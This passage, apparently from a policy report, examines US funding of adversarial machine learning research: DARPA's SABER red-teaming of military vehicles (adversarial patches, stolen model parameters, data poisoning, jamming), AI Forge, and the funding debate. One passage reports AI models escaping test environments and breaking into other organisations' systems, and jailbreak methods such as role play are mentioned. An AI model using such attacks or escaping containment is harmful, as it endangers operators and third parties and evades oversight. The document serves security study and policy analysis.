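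Glare, rain and the viewing angle also change what the camera records. An attacker can design the patch to work across many simulated views, but it will then usually work less well in any one of them. The vehicle also keeps taking new pictures as it moves, so a patch that hides a ditch in one frame is of little use if the vehicle detects the ditch in the next.

Extra sensors can help or hurt the defender, depending on what the attacker wants. SABER's ground vehicle was likely to have a thermal camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as an ordinary camera. To lidar, a printed patch is just a flat surface. Suppose an attacker has a separate trick for the ordinary camera, the thermal camera and the lidar, and each trick works half the time, independently of the others. The chance of hiding an obstacle from all three at once is

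$$0.5^3=12.5\%$$

But suppose the attacker only wants to slow the vehicle down, and the vehicle brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle. The attacker then succeeds 87.5% of the time, because creating a false obstacle in at least one of the three sensors is enough. A vehicle that brakes only when at least two sensors report an obstacle would be harder to stop this way, but it would be easier to hide a real obstacle from it. In DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA replied that the attackers would need to consider effects on several.

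Limited access to the model may be the biggest obstacle to attacking a military system. Most laboratory attacks use the model's parameters. Black-box attacks don't need them but usually take hundreds of queries, and an enemy can't send hundreds of test pictures to the computer inside a drone and read the answers. Attackers can train a substitute model instead, but it is likely to be a poor copy if they have never seen the military's training data and don't know what kind of network the drone uses.

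### Combining AI attacks with hacking and jamming

An attacker who can't meet laboratory conditions may be able to create them. In one of the solicitation's examples, the red team hacks into a vehicle, copies the model's parameters and uses them to design a better attack. Suppose a patch works 60% of the time if the attackers have the parameters and 10% of the time if they don't, and the hack succeeds 40% of the time. The overall success rate is

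$$0.4\times 0.6+0.6\times 0.1=30\%$$

which is three times what the patch would achieve alone.

Hackers could also poison the data that the owner uses to retrain the model. In DARPA's example, the poisoned model still performs well on test ranges but badly in one specific environment, so ordinary testing would miss the damage. An attacker could also poison the data without hacking, for example by altering the scenery where they know a vehicle collects its training pictures.

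Electronic warfare, the use of radio and other emissions to jam or deceive equipment, offers attackers another route. Bastian's briefing describes drones that use AI to complete a mission after an enemy has jammed the link to their human operator. An attacker could therefore jam the link to leave the AI in control, then feed its sensors misleading data.

The briefing identifies eight places to attack, including the scenery, the sensors, the training database and the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". That is a fair criticism of much of the research the armed services funded in the 2010s, which mostly assumed the attacker had access.

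Every extra step can also fail. Poisoned data has no effect unless the owner retrains the model on it, and DARPA told bidders that it couldn't guarantee retraining would happen in the exercises. A hack takes time, and the owner may notice it.

DARPA prohibited some attacks in SABER. The red team may tamper with a model so that it steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly. The rule keeps the programme focused on attacks against AI, but it also means that SABER can't show whether attacking the AI is the easiest way to stop a vehicle. An enemy that has broken into the vehicle's computers might just switch off the engine, and one facing a small drone might shoot it down. Armies, like phishers, have reason to choose the cheapest attack that works, although armies have more to gain.

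### Two vehicles and eight experiments

SABER's plan divides the work among three groups. Companies and universities supply attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a single toolkit. The developers of the vehicles lend their systems. A government team, which may include national laboratories and other research centres, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the contractors' help.

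| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System under test | Autonomous off-road vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Expected sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal |
| Attackers' aim | Reduce average speed on the way to a goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Where bidders should expect to travel | Seattle | West Point, New York |

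Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the attackers use only existing tools, which gives a baseline. Between experiments they have several weeks or months to work out what failed and build something better. This makes the exercise a more realistic test than a single trial, because a determined enemy would do the same.

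The vehicles' owners have less reason to adapt. DARPA told bidders that the red team would share feedback with the owners, but that making the vehicles more robust was outside the programme's scope. If the owners make few changes to the vehicles between experiments, any rise in scores will be partly because the attackers have come to know the same target better.

DARPA has not publicly confirmed which ground vehicle it is using. One bidder assumed in a question that the vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road driving without GPS or maps, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. In January 2026 DARPA announced that RACER had finished its final tests and was ready for transition to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). If the bidder was right, DARPA declared the technology ready before SABER's contractors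 started attacking it.

The solicitation rules out giving the attackers passwords, preinstalled backdoors or a copy of the model before an attack. But DARPA said in its answers to bidders that the exercises will try several levels of access. Besides white-box and black-box tests, it lists gray-box tests, in which the attackers know part of the model, and "hidden-box" tests, in which they apparently can't query it.

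Comparing these levels could be one of SABER's most useful results. If an attack cuts the vehicle's speed by 40% when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but by 5% without it, the owner should spend money on keeping the model secret. If the two figures are close, secrecy offers little protection and the model itself needs to be made more robust.

SABER covers only AI that interprets sensor data, such as a model that recognises targets. DARPA told bidders that language models were out of scope, so the exercises won't test the military's exposure to prompt injection.

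### A score that can reward doing nothing

DARPA measures the red team with a single number:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

- $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If its average speed falls from 10 to 8 miles an hour, $P$ is 0.8.
- $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
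- The three $\theta$ values are weights that add up to 1. They set how much each factor matters in a given exercise.

A higher score is better for the attackers. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

Including time and cost is an improvement on most academic papers, which ignore both. But the formula can give a red team that does nothing a higher score than one that attacks. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and an attack has $P=0.8$, $T=0.6$ and $C=0.4$. Its score is 1/0.65, or 1.54. A red team that does nothing leaves $P$ at 1 but spends no time or money, so it scores 1/0.5, or 2.

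DARPA can avoid this by giving performance most of the weight. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the attack scores 1.30 and doing nothing scores 1.11. The solicitation does not specify the weights and allows them to differ between the two exercises.

Even with sensible weights, attackers could achieve a 40% improvement partly by working faster and more cheaply, without slowing the vehicle any further. Readers of SABER's results therefore need to see $P$ on its own. The headline score is also a poor measure of absolute risk, because it depends on how effective the baseline attack was.

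Another concern is that SABER's government team will be judging its own work, since it designs and carries out the attacks and also assesses their effect. TrojAI kept these jobs separate by having NIST, which had no detector to promote, run the tests. SABER's team does have less of a commercial motive than a contractor would, and average speed is hard to exaggerate.

### Contracts so far

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the earliest known contracts date from 1 February 2026.

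| Contractor | Value | Known role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | $4.7 million | Not stated in the award notice |
| Kitware | $4 million | Physical attacks on AI |
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | Techniques and tools for assessing vehicles |

The Lockheed Martin figure comes from BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the award notice. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year award in May and is working with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. BAE's contract runs until the end of January 2028 and attracted 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026).

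SABER's product is a way of finding weaknesses, and the vehicles' owners will have to fix them. DARPA told bidders that it was not seeking defences, but some of the publicity gives the impression that these companies are building them. Military & Aerospace Electronics headlined its article on BAE's award *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect against attacks.

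SABER has likely customers, which GAO considered very important. DARPA named the operational test office, U.S. Cyber Command and an Army office that supplies simulation and training equipment as intended recipients, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the National Security Agency was also involved. These organisations already run or oversee attacks on military systems, so they have an obvious use for the toolkit. CDAO had a less specific need for GARD's software.

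If DARPA has kept to its timetable, counted from February 2026, the attackers had completed three of the four ground experiments by the end of November. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish most of them, because anyone attending the exercises needs a security clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Secrecy makes sense for a list of ways to stop a military vehicle, but it means the public may not find out how many of the laboratory attacks worked.

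## How much is spent, and through which channels

The three SABER contracts with published values total $12.6 million. If Lockheed Martin's runs for about two years, as BAE's and Kitware's do, DARPA is paying the three companies about $6 million a year to attack military AI. The whole programme costs more because the government team and the exercises also have to be funded.

Individual awards like these provide some of the most reliable figures on the cost of research in this field. The table shows several of them as yearly rates. AI Forge, in the fourth row, is a program for university research that DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026.

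| Recipient | Source of the money | Total | Length | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Gong, Duke | Army grant | $360,000 | 3 years | $120,000 |
| Soheil Feizi, Maryland | ONR grant | More than $500,000 | 3 years | More than $166,000 |
| Tom Goldstein's team | DARPA (GARD) | $3.1 million | 4 years | $775,000 |
| One university project | AI Forge, first round | Up to $1.5 million | 1 year | Up to $1.5 million |
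| BAE Systems | DARPA (SABER) | $3.9 million | 2 years | $1.95 million |

BAE has to pay engineers to build tools that work on a real vehicle, so its higher rate doesn't mean DARPA is getting more research for its money.

### From single awards to budgets

If each of GARD's 15 or so partners had received $3.1 million, the size of Goldstein's award, the programme would have cost about $47 million, or $12 million a year. This is only a rough guess, because partners often shared a contract and the testbed may have cost more than the research. The budget justifications that DARPA sends to Congress describe individual programmes and would be a better guide.

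DARPA's overall spending on AI was much larger. In September 2018 it announced plans to invest more than $2 billion over several years, and $47 million is a little over 2% of that. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), published a month after GARD's launch, the agency requested $442.6 million for information and communications technology in fiscal year 2020 and planned to raise this to $506.3 million by 2024. A programme costing $12 million a year would be less than 3% of that budget line.

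Spending has since become harder to track. According to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, the request for the same line in fiscal 2026 was zero. DARPA probably moved the work rather than stopping it. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes another DARPA line, with a 2026 request of $1.6 billion, that covers AI and cyber security. That total can't be treated as AI spending, because the line also covers materials, electronics, quantum technology and logistics.

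ONR's spending on adversarial machine learning is spread across grants in several fields. If all 32 of its 2022 Young Investigator awards had been the size of Feizi's, they would have cost about $16 million over three years, but they covered the full range of research the Navy wants from young scientists. A grant for general machine learning can also pay for an attack paper, as one did for Poison Frogs, so even a complete list of ONR's awards would not give an exact total for this subject.

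IARPA's budget is classified, so the public can learn who won a contract more easily than what the agency spends in a year. TrojAI's prime performers are known, for example. Some of the awards may also appear in the Army's contract records, because the Army Research Office jointly issued the programme's announcement, but those records would leave out whatever IARPA spent on its own staff and on secret work.

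The latest defence request, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (fiscal 2027), is $1.45 trillion according to the Congressional Research Service, 44% more than Congress provided for 2026. About $350 billion of this depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. The three SABER contracts cost roughly $4 a year for every million dollars requested, so the total can't be used to predict what will happen to programmes this small. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), breaks down the research part of the request by budget line.

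### The one per cent claim

The best-known estimate of the field's share of AI funding comes from Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA. In September 2019, while running a think tank at Georgetown University, he told a conference that less than 1% of AI research and development funding went to AI security. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reported the remark but gave no dollar amounts and did not explain how he reached the figure.

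Matheny had just described adversarial examples, trojans and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct the data it learned from. He therefore seems to have used "AI security" to mean research on attacks against AI systems, not the use of AI to defend ordinary computers. It is much less clear what total he was comparing this with. It might have been US government research, or it might have included companies, which would make a share below 1% far less surprising.

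Matheny was in a good position to know, since he had seen intelligence budgets that outsiders can't see. But he was also arguing for more spending, and he warned that neglecting security now could mean spending billions of dollars on repairs later.

Others soon repeated the estimate with small changes. In *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, Buchanan credited Matheny, his colleague at Georgetown, but wrote "around 1%" instead of "less than one percent". By May 2020, what the estimate covered had also changed. An article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2020) cites "credible estimates" that 1% goes to machine learning "security and safety".

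The 2020 version is a stronger claim than Buchanan's. Safety usually includes preventing accidents that involve no attacker, so if security and safety together received 1%, security alone received less. But the 2020 article included no new count to support the claim. Buchanan was passing on one man's estimate, and the article may well have been doing the same.

No later estimate with a documented method appears to have confirmed or replaced Matheny's. Paper counts suggest that the field was changing quickly when he spoke. In a count by the security company Adversa, cited in Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, the number of AI security papers posted to one large preprint site rose from 56 in 2016 to more than 1,500 in 2019. Paper counts are a poor measure of spending, because a theoretical paper may take a few months of a student's time, while a TrojAI data set took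 thousands of training runs. Still, if Matheny's estimate relied on budgets from even two years earlier, it may have been out of date when he gave it, and it is certainly too old to describe funding in 2026.

A new estimate would first have to define the numerator and the denominator. Suppose, using invented figures, that the government spends $50 million on attacks and defences, $100 million on other AI safety work, and $5 billion on AI research as a whole. Now suppose it starts another $5 billion of projects that use AI to study chemistry or physics.

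| What counts as security | What counts as AI research | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks and defences | Research on AI | 1% |
| Attacks, defences and other safety work | Research on AI | 3% |
| Attacks and defences | Research on AI and science done with AI | 0.5% |
| Attacks, defences and other safety work | Research on AI and science done with AI | 1.5% |

The highest share is six times the lowest, although the same people are doing the same security research in every row.

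In July, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a set of 278 projects led by the Energy Department that use AI to speed up science. Including the Genesis Mission in total AI research spending makes the security share look smaller, so people can include it or leave it out to suit their argument. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but most of the projects presumably aim to produce scientific results rather than better AI, so leaving them out seems more useful for judging whether AI research neglects security.

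### AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies. It called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026 to carry it out.

DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that many problems important to national security get too little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use. This argument is less convincing for prompt injection, because companies lose customers when criminals trick their chatbots and so already have a reason to work on it. They have less reason to build a model that can keep learning on a battlefield while an enemy tampers with its data.

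DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research agenda, sets out 15 challenges, five each in interpretability (understanding why a model or agent behaves as it does), control (keeping it within its operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness. Only the five robustness challenges count as security under a narrow definition, but nearly all 15 count under the 2020 definition of "security and safety".

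One of the five concerns poisoned training data. DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee the integrity of text collected from the whole internet, and that an attacker may need to poison only a small, fixed number of files, as Souly and colleagues found. It therefore wants models that withstand poisoned data. Researchers might prove a limit on how much any suspect part of the data can change a model's behaviour, or design tests that reveal a backdoor even if the poisoned files are never found. TrojAI mostly looked for backdoors in finished models, whereas this work would try to produce models with fewer of them. Doing so may make models much less accurate, as adding noise during training did for Geiping and colleagues.

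Another challenge is to defend systems against attackers who keep probing them, including AI programs that could launch thousands of probes a second. DARPA wants software that recognises the probing and responds without making the system unusable for other users. The stated aim is to raise the attacker's costs, which a defence can do even if somebody eventually beats it. This is more modest than GARD's search for lasting defences, and probably more realistic.

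DARPA also wants groups of agents to keep working after an enemy has taken over some of them. Suppose five drones share a map, and each obstacle goes on the map only if most of them report it. It would take three captured drones to add a false obstacle. Researchers would have to design rules for sharing information that still work when some agents send false reports, and ways to identify and isolate those agents. DARPA's eventual goal is systems that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure, which sounds much like the kind of guarantee that GARD failed to reach.

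The challenge on continual learning deals with systems that update themselves from new data as they operate. An attacker can corrupt such a system slowly, with changes that look like ordinary shifts in the weather or terrain. DARPA wants methods that distinguish these attacks from real shifts and can remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model. It holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. That may be true for a drone facing an enemy that changes tactics every day, but retraining a system every few months on checked data gives an attacker fewer chances to corrupt it.

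The last of the five is measurement. Officials who certify military systems need reliable test results, so DARPA wants common metrics, realistic assumptions about attackers and repeatable tests. Tests that use adaptive attacks are hard to repeat, because a person has to design each attack and two skilled people may not find the same weakness.

### Award sizes and the role of companies

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. For the first round, *About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, gives a lower cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead. At that cap, a university that charges overhead at half of its direct costs would have $1 million for the research. NSF's version of the launch announcement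 gave no award sizes.

These are large sums for one year of university research, but a doctoral student needs funding for several years. A professor without an existing team may spend much of the year recruiting. The format seems better suited to extending promising work than to the open-ended research behind many of the early attack papers.

AI Forge won't add much to the field's total funding unless it grows. If DARPA made ten awards a year at the first-round cap and a third of them went to adversarial robustness, the field would get about $5 million a year from the program, a little less than the three SABER contracts.

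The cap excludes computing, which can be a large expense. Applicants estimate their cloud computing or model access needs separately, with no fixed limit per project, so an award's published value may be well below the project's actual cost.

Computing and models make up much of what frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models, are supposed to contribute. In return, DARPA offers them help from university researchers, more credibility in national security and a chance to shape how the government verifies AI systems. Eight of these companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies attended a workshop in January 2026 that helped choose the challenges.

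That last offer creates a conflict of interest, because companies that sell models to the military would gain from tests their models can pass. But they also know the most about how their models fail, so leaving them out would probably make the research worse. One safeguard is that projects should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which lets outsiders check the tests. SABER's results, by contrast, may stay secret.

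The rules also exclude national laboratories and other federally sponsored research centres, including several that tested TrojAI's detectors, so AI Forge will have to find similar experience elsewhere.

### What has happened since the launch

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request. They are weaker evidence of urgent national demand than DARPA claimed, because each university could send only one response, of up to eight pages, and had an obvious reason to send it when DARPA was using the responses to build its list of interested institutions. The responses do show that AI Forge can reach well beyond the few universities that dominate the early attack papers. The list includes Dakota State and the University of Central Arkansas as well as Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

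Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. A university may submit one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge. This limit gives smaller universities a better chance, but a university with five strong security groups has to pick one to lead a bid. The others may join teams elsewhere. A council invites some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners.

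GovSignals lists IARPA, the Navy, the Army and the Air Force among the programme's government sponsors but does not break down who pays. In August 2026 its site showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced any awards since.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, in four areas, of which AI assurance is new. Only two of the nine are on adversarial robustness, one about adaptive adversaries and the other about keeping AI secure and available after an attack or disruption. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge, although a team could perhaps study it under the latter. If money were divided evenly among the challenges, robustness would fall from 33% of the programme to 22%.

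DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. This lets the programme respond to new attacks, but the projects last a year, so the challenges may change twice before a team finishes.

### Civilian and company money

The twelve attack papers discussed earlier credit NSF and the military equally often, which suggests that the two matter about equally to this field. Cuts to NSF could therefore reduce research on attacks even if defence spending rose. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved about $8.8 billion. These figures indicate how secure NSF's funding is, but not how much it spends on adversarial machine learning, because they cover every science it supports.

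The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is more than the rough estimate for all four years of GARD, but only part of the institute's work is about attacks on AI. It also tests advanced models for many other dangers, including whether they could help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies fund research through their own staff, gifts to universities and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. That program mostly covers ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of customer accounts, so counting it as spending on adversarial machine learning would be misleading. A closer match is a contest Anthropic ran in February 2025, which invited people to jailbreak a model protected by a new filter and paid out $55,000 in total.

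OpenAI's highest bounty is less than Gong's Army grant pays in a single year. A grant pays for the researcher's time whether or not the work succeeds, while a contest pays only the winners, so the prize money does not reflect all the work done. If 100 people each spend a week on a problem and four of them share $55,000, the company receives about two years of work, most of it from people who earned nothing.

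## Should the funding grow?

Spending figures can't show whether the government should spend more. A field could be overfunded at 1% of a budget or underfunded at 10%, depending on what the next million dollars would buy. Most people who have argued about this accept that AI systems are easy to attack, but they disagree about who should pay for the research and what kind to fund.

### The case for spending more

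Companies tend to underfund security research because they can't keep its benefits to themselves. Suppose ten companies use similar models, and an undiscovered attack would cost each of them $2 million. Finding the attack and fixing the models would cost $5 million and save $20 million in all, but no single company will spend $5 million to save itself $2 million. Economists call this a public good problem, and the usual remedy is government funding.

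The example assumes that the companies share a weakness. AI companies often do, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, said in its June 2026 announcement that when hackers find a hole in one company's system, somebody usually exploits it in another company's soon afterwards.

Jason Matheny, who made the one per cent estimate, also warned that later repairs could cost billions. C4ISRNET quotes him as saying that many of the techniques in use in 2019 "were built without intelligent adversaries in mind".

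Two recent discoveries in cryptography show why it matters to find weaknesses before a system is in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, so nobody had to replace anything. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. Both companies and everyone else who relies on that cryptography now have to replace it.

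The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, also wanted more spending. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, part of its 2021 final report, called the protection of AI systems an afterthought, with too little investment in research. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The Commission recommended that every agency work out how attackers could target its AI and how to defend it, and that agencies have dedicated red teams, which they could share because so few people have the skills.

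The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted big increases in federal research budgets, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The increases were for AI research in general, so we can't tell from them what share the Commission would have given to security. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them and operators won't use them. The government would then lose the benefit of AI it had already paid for, even if no enemy attacked it.

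Reese and colleagues came to a similar view after running TrojAI. They advised organisations that use AI in critical roles to set up a red team or certification body, combine several layers of defence, and keep investing in security research.

These three sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Matheny had directed IARPA, which ran TrojAI, and was also a member of the Commission.

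Critics can accept the public good argument and still oppose an increase, because the argument shows that companies will spend too little but not how much a government should add. Early discovery also saves money only if somebody can fix the problem. Engineers could abandon HAWK, but nobody has found a general fix for adversarial examples since researchers described them in 2013. The Commission insisted that the threat was "not hypothetical", but some of its examples of documented attacks came from an early version of MITRE's catalogue, which mixes researchers' demonstrations with real crimes. Apruzzese and colleagues later found no real attackers who computed gradients.

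### Paying for different research

Some of the sharpest criticism of adversarial machine learning comes from people who helped build the field. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr had between them broken many of the defences described earlier.

"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. A jailbreak is meant to make a model produce something harmful, but "harmful" has no agreed definition and the attacker can write a prompt of any length. If a model repeats a harmful sentence because a user asked it to, the output is arguably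 harmful but tells the user nothing new.

Adversarial training on images relies on a gradient attack to find nearly the worst possible input. No automatic search works as well on text. People still find the best jailbreaks by hand, with methods such as role play or a long conversation that gradually gets the model to break its rules. A defender who trains a model against known jailbreaks therefore has little idea what the worst one would look like.

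Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge model flags 80 of them. A defence that filters answers with a similar model will block the same 80. The judge model then flags none of the remaining answers, so the measured attack success rate is zero, although 20 harmful answers got through.

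Companies update their models without notice, so another team may not be able to reproduce a result a few months later. Testing a backdoor properly means training a model twice, once with the poisoned data and once without it, and one training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

If researchers can't tell a good defence from a bad one, a bigger budget may buy more papers without making anyone safer. Rando and colleagues still support laboratory research, but they want each paper to state whether it is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For work on scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, such as the older one of resisting attacks that can change pixels only within a set limit. In their view, researchers who can't solve those problems are unlikely to secure a general-purpose language model.

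Their account of prompt injection gives more support to people who want realistic tests. Measuring these attacks properly requires an agent with working tools and realistic tasks, but many studies only simulate these because building them is expensive. An agency could pay for a test environment that every team could use, as IARPA paid for TrojAI's models.

Money could also go to ordinary computer security. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after AI models at several organisations had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The signatories wrote that the incidents could be seen as a failure to make models behave predictably, or as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice. They want developers to keep hacking-capable models offline by default, and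 an international body to set standards and record failures, with incident reports eventually becoming public.

The signatories include Battista Biggio, lead author of the 2013 Sardinian evasion paper, and Giovanni Apruzzese. The signatories also called for more research on AI safety, so their letter doesn't support cutting that research. The incidents weren't adversarial machine learning in the usual sense, because no outsider had fooled the models. But the same precautions limit the damage from prompt injection. If the highway department's agent can't send email outside the department, it can't forward the department's mailbox to an outside attacker, even if the attacker's message fools it.

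But isolation makes the agent less useful. The agent has to read email from strangers to do its job, and a department that blocked all outside email would have no use for it. DARPA is already funding work on this trade-off. Its AI Forge agenda includes sandboxes that limit what an agent can do without making it useless, and tests that predict how an agent will behave in use.

Realistic tests also depend on laboratory work, because testers need attacks to try. SABER's contractors are adapting techniques that academics developed over a decade, mostly on models they could inspect. Realistic tests are also expensive. BAE's SABER contract costs about 16 times as much per year as Neil Gong's Army grant, and a result for one off-road vehicle may not apply to another.

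Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that problems look harder because researchers have finally moved on from toy examples to real systems, which would mean the field is already heading in the right direction. Supporters of this view can point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best ones.

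### Leaving it to the companies that build the models

AI companies have the models, the computing power and staff who can inspect every parameter, while university researchers often have to test a product from outside. Few prominent people seem to argue that the government should therefore stop funding this research altogether, but DARPA hopes companies will eventually take over some of the work. One purpose of AI Forge is to reduce the risk of these research areas enough for companies to invest in them.

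The December 2026 cryptography announcement supports relying on companies. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They also began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years, and now aim to finish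 in the first half of 2027.

The companies found the weaknesses because they test what a model can do before they release it, and they told officials before the public, so no agency had to design a programme to get this warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called such cooperation "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

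But the companies had found a flaw in mathematics that everyone uses, so reporting it didn't make their own products look bad. A company that discovers a reliable jailbreak for its best-selling model has more reason to keep quiet. A better test of whether the public can rely on companies would be how often they report serious flaws in their own models before outsiders do. Rando and Carlini both worked at Anthropic when they published their criticism of the field, which is some evidence in the companies' favour.

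The companies also depended on government-funded work. Officials could judge the findings because the NSA employs cryptographers, and replacements were available because NIST had spent nearly eight years choosing post-quantum standards through a public competition. No equivalent replacement is ready for a language model that follows an attacker's instructions.

Outsiders can't check the December findings. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's earlier discoveries, explains how much this can matter. Anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem.

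*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the December discovery new and valid. The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The public therefore has a second government's confirmation but can't see the evidence.

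The announcement went badly at first. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum standards. On Wednesday the NSA urged a faster move to those standards and joined two other government bodies in denying that there was any immediate and widespread threat. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The coordinated statements came only on Saturday.

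Relying on companies makes least sense for military systems. An AI company earns nothing by finding out whether a printed patch can hide a ditch from an Army vehicle, and it can't run the experiment unless the Army lends it a vehicle. DARPA justifies AI Forge in much the same way.

### Civilian money

Mike Mansfield, a US senator, is the best-known advocate of moving research from military to civilian funders. In 1969 he persuaded Congress to bar the Pentagon from funding research that had no direct relationship to a military function, and he wanted agencies such as NSF to take over the rest. Congress loosened the rule the following year. Mansfield was talking about science in general, and nobody prominent appears to be calling for civilian-only funding of adversarial machine learning today.

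The argument still partly holds in this field. Military sponsors choose problems that matter to them. SABER, for example, leaves out language models, which far more people use than off-road military vehicles. Sponsors can also restrict what researchers publish, as DARPA does in SABER. If a university's best security group works on such a project, other researchers may never learn what it found.

Intelligence agencies can fund open research, and TrojAI is the best example. IARPA paid for it, and outsiders could still use its models and enter its leaderboard. Reese and colleagues described this openness as typical of how IARPA tackles hard problems. Ordinary grants from the armed services usually allow publication too. Secrecy seems to depend more on what researchers test than on who pays. A civilian agency that tested real military drones would probably have to keep the results secret too.

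Defenders of military funding also argue that it is larger and longer-term. The Air Force award that supported Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation was about four years old when the paper came out, and IARPA extended TrojAI when language models became important. But NSF also awards grants that last several years, so the larger scale of military funding is the stronger argument. NSF has to support every science from a budget that the administration recently tried to cut by more than half, so replacing the military's contribution would mean taking money from other fields or persuading Congress to provide more.

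Sponsors can also split the work between military and civilian bodies, as IARPA did by having NIST score TrojAI's detectors. AI Forge also combines the two. A military sponsor can still choose the topics under such arrangements, but another body helps judge the quality of the results.

### NIST's mathematical argument for constant updating

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Vassilev. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests, can stop every harmful prompt. If there is always another way through, testing can never end, which seems to support permanent funding.

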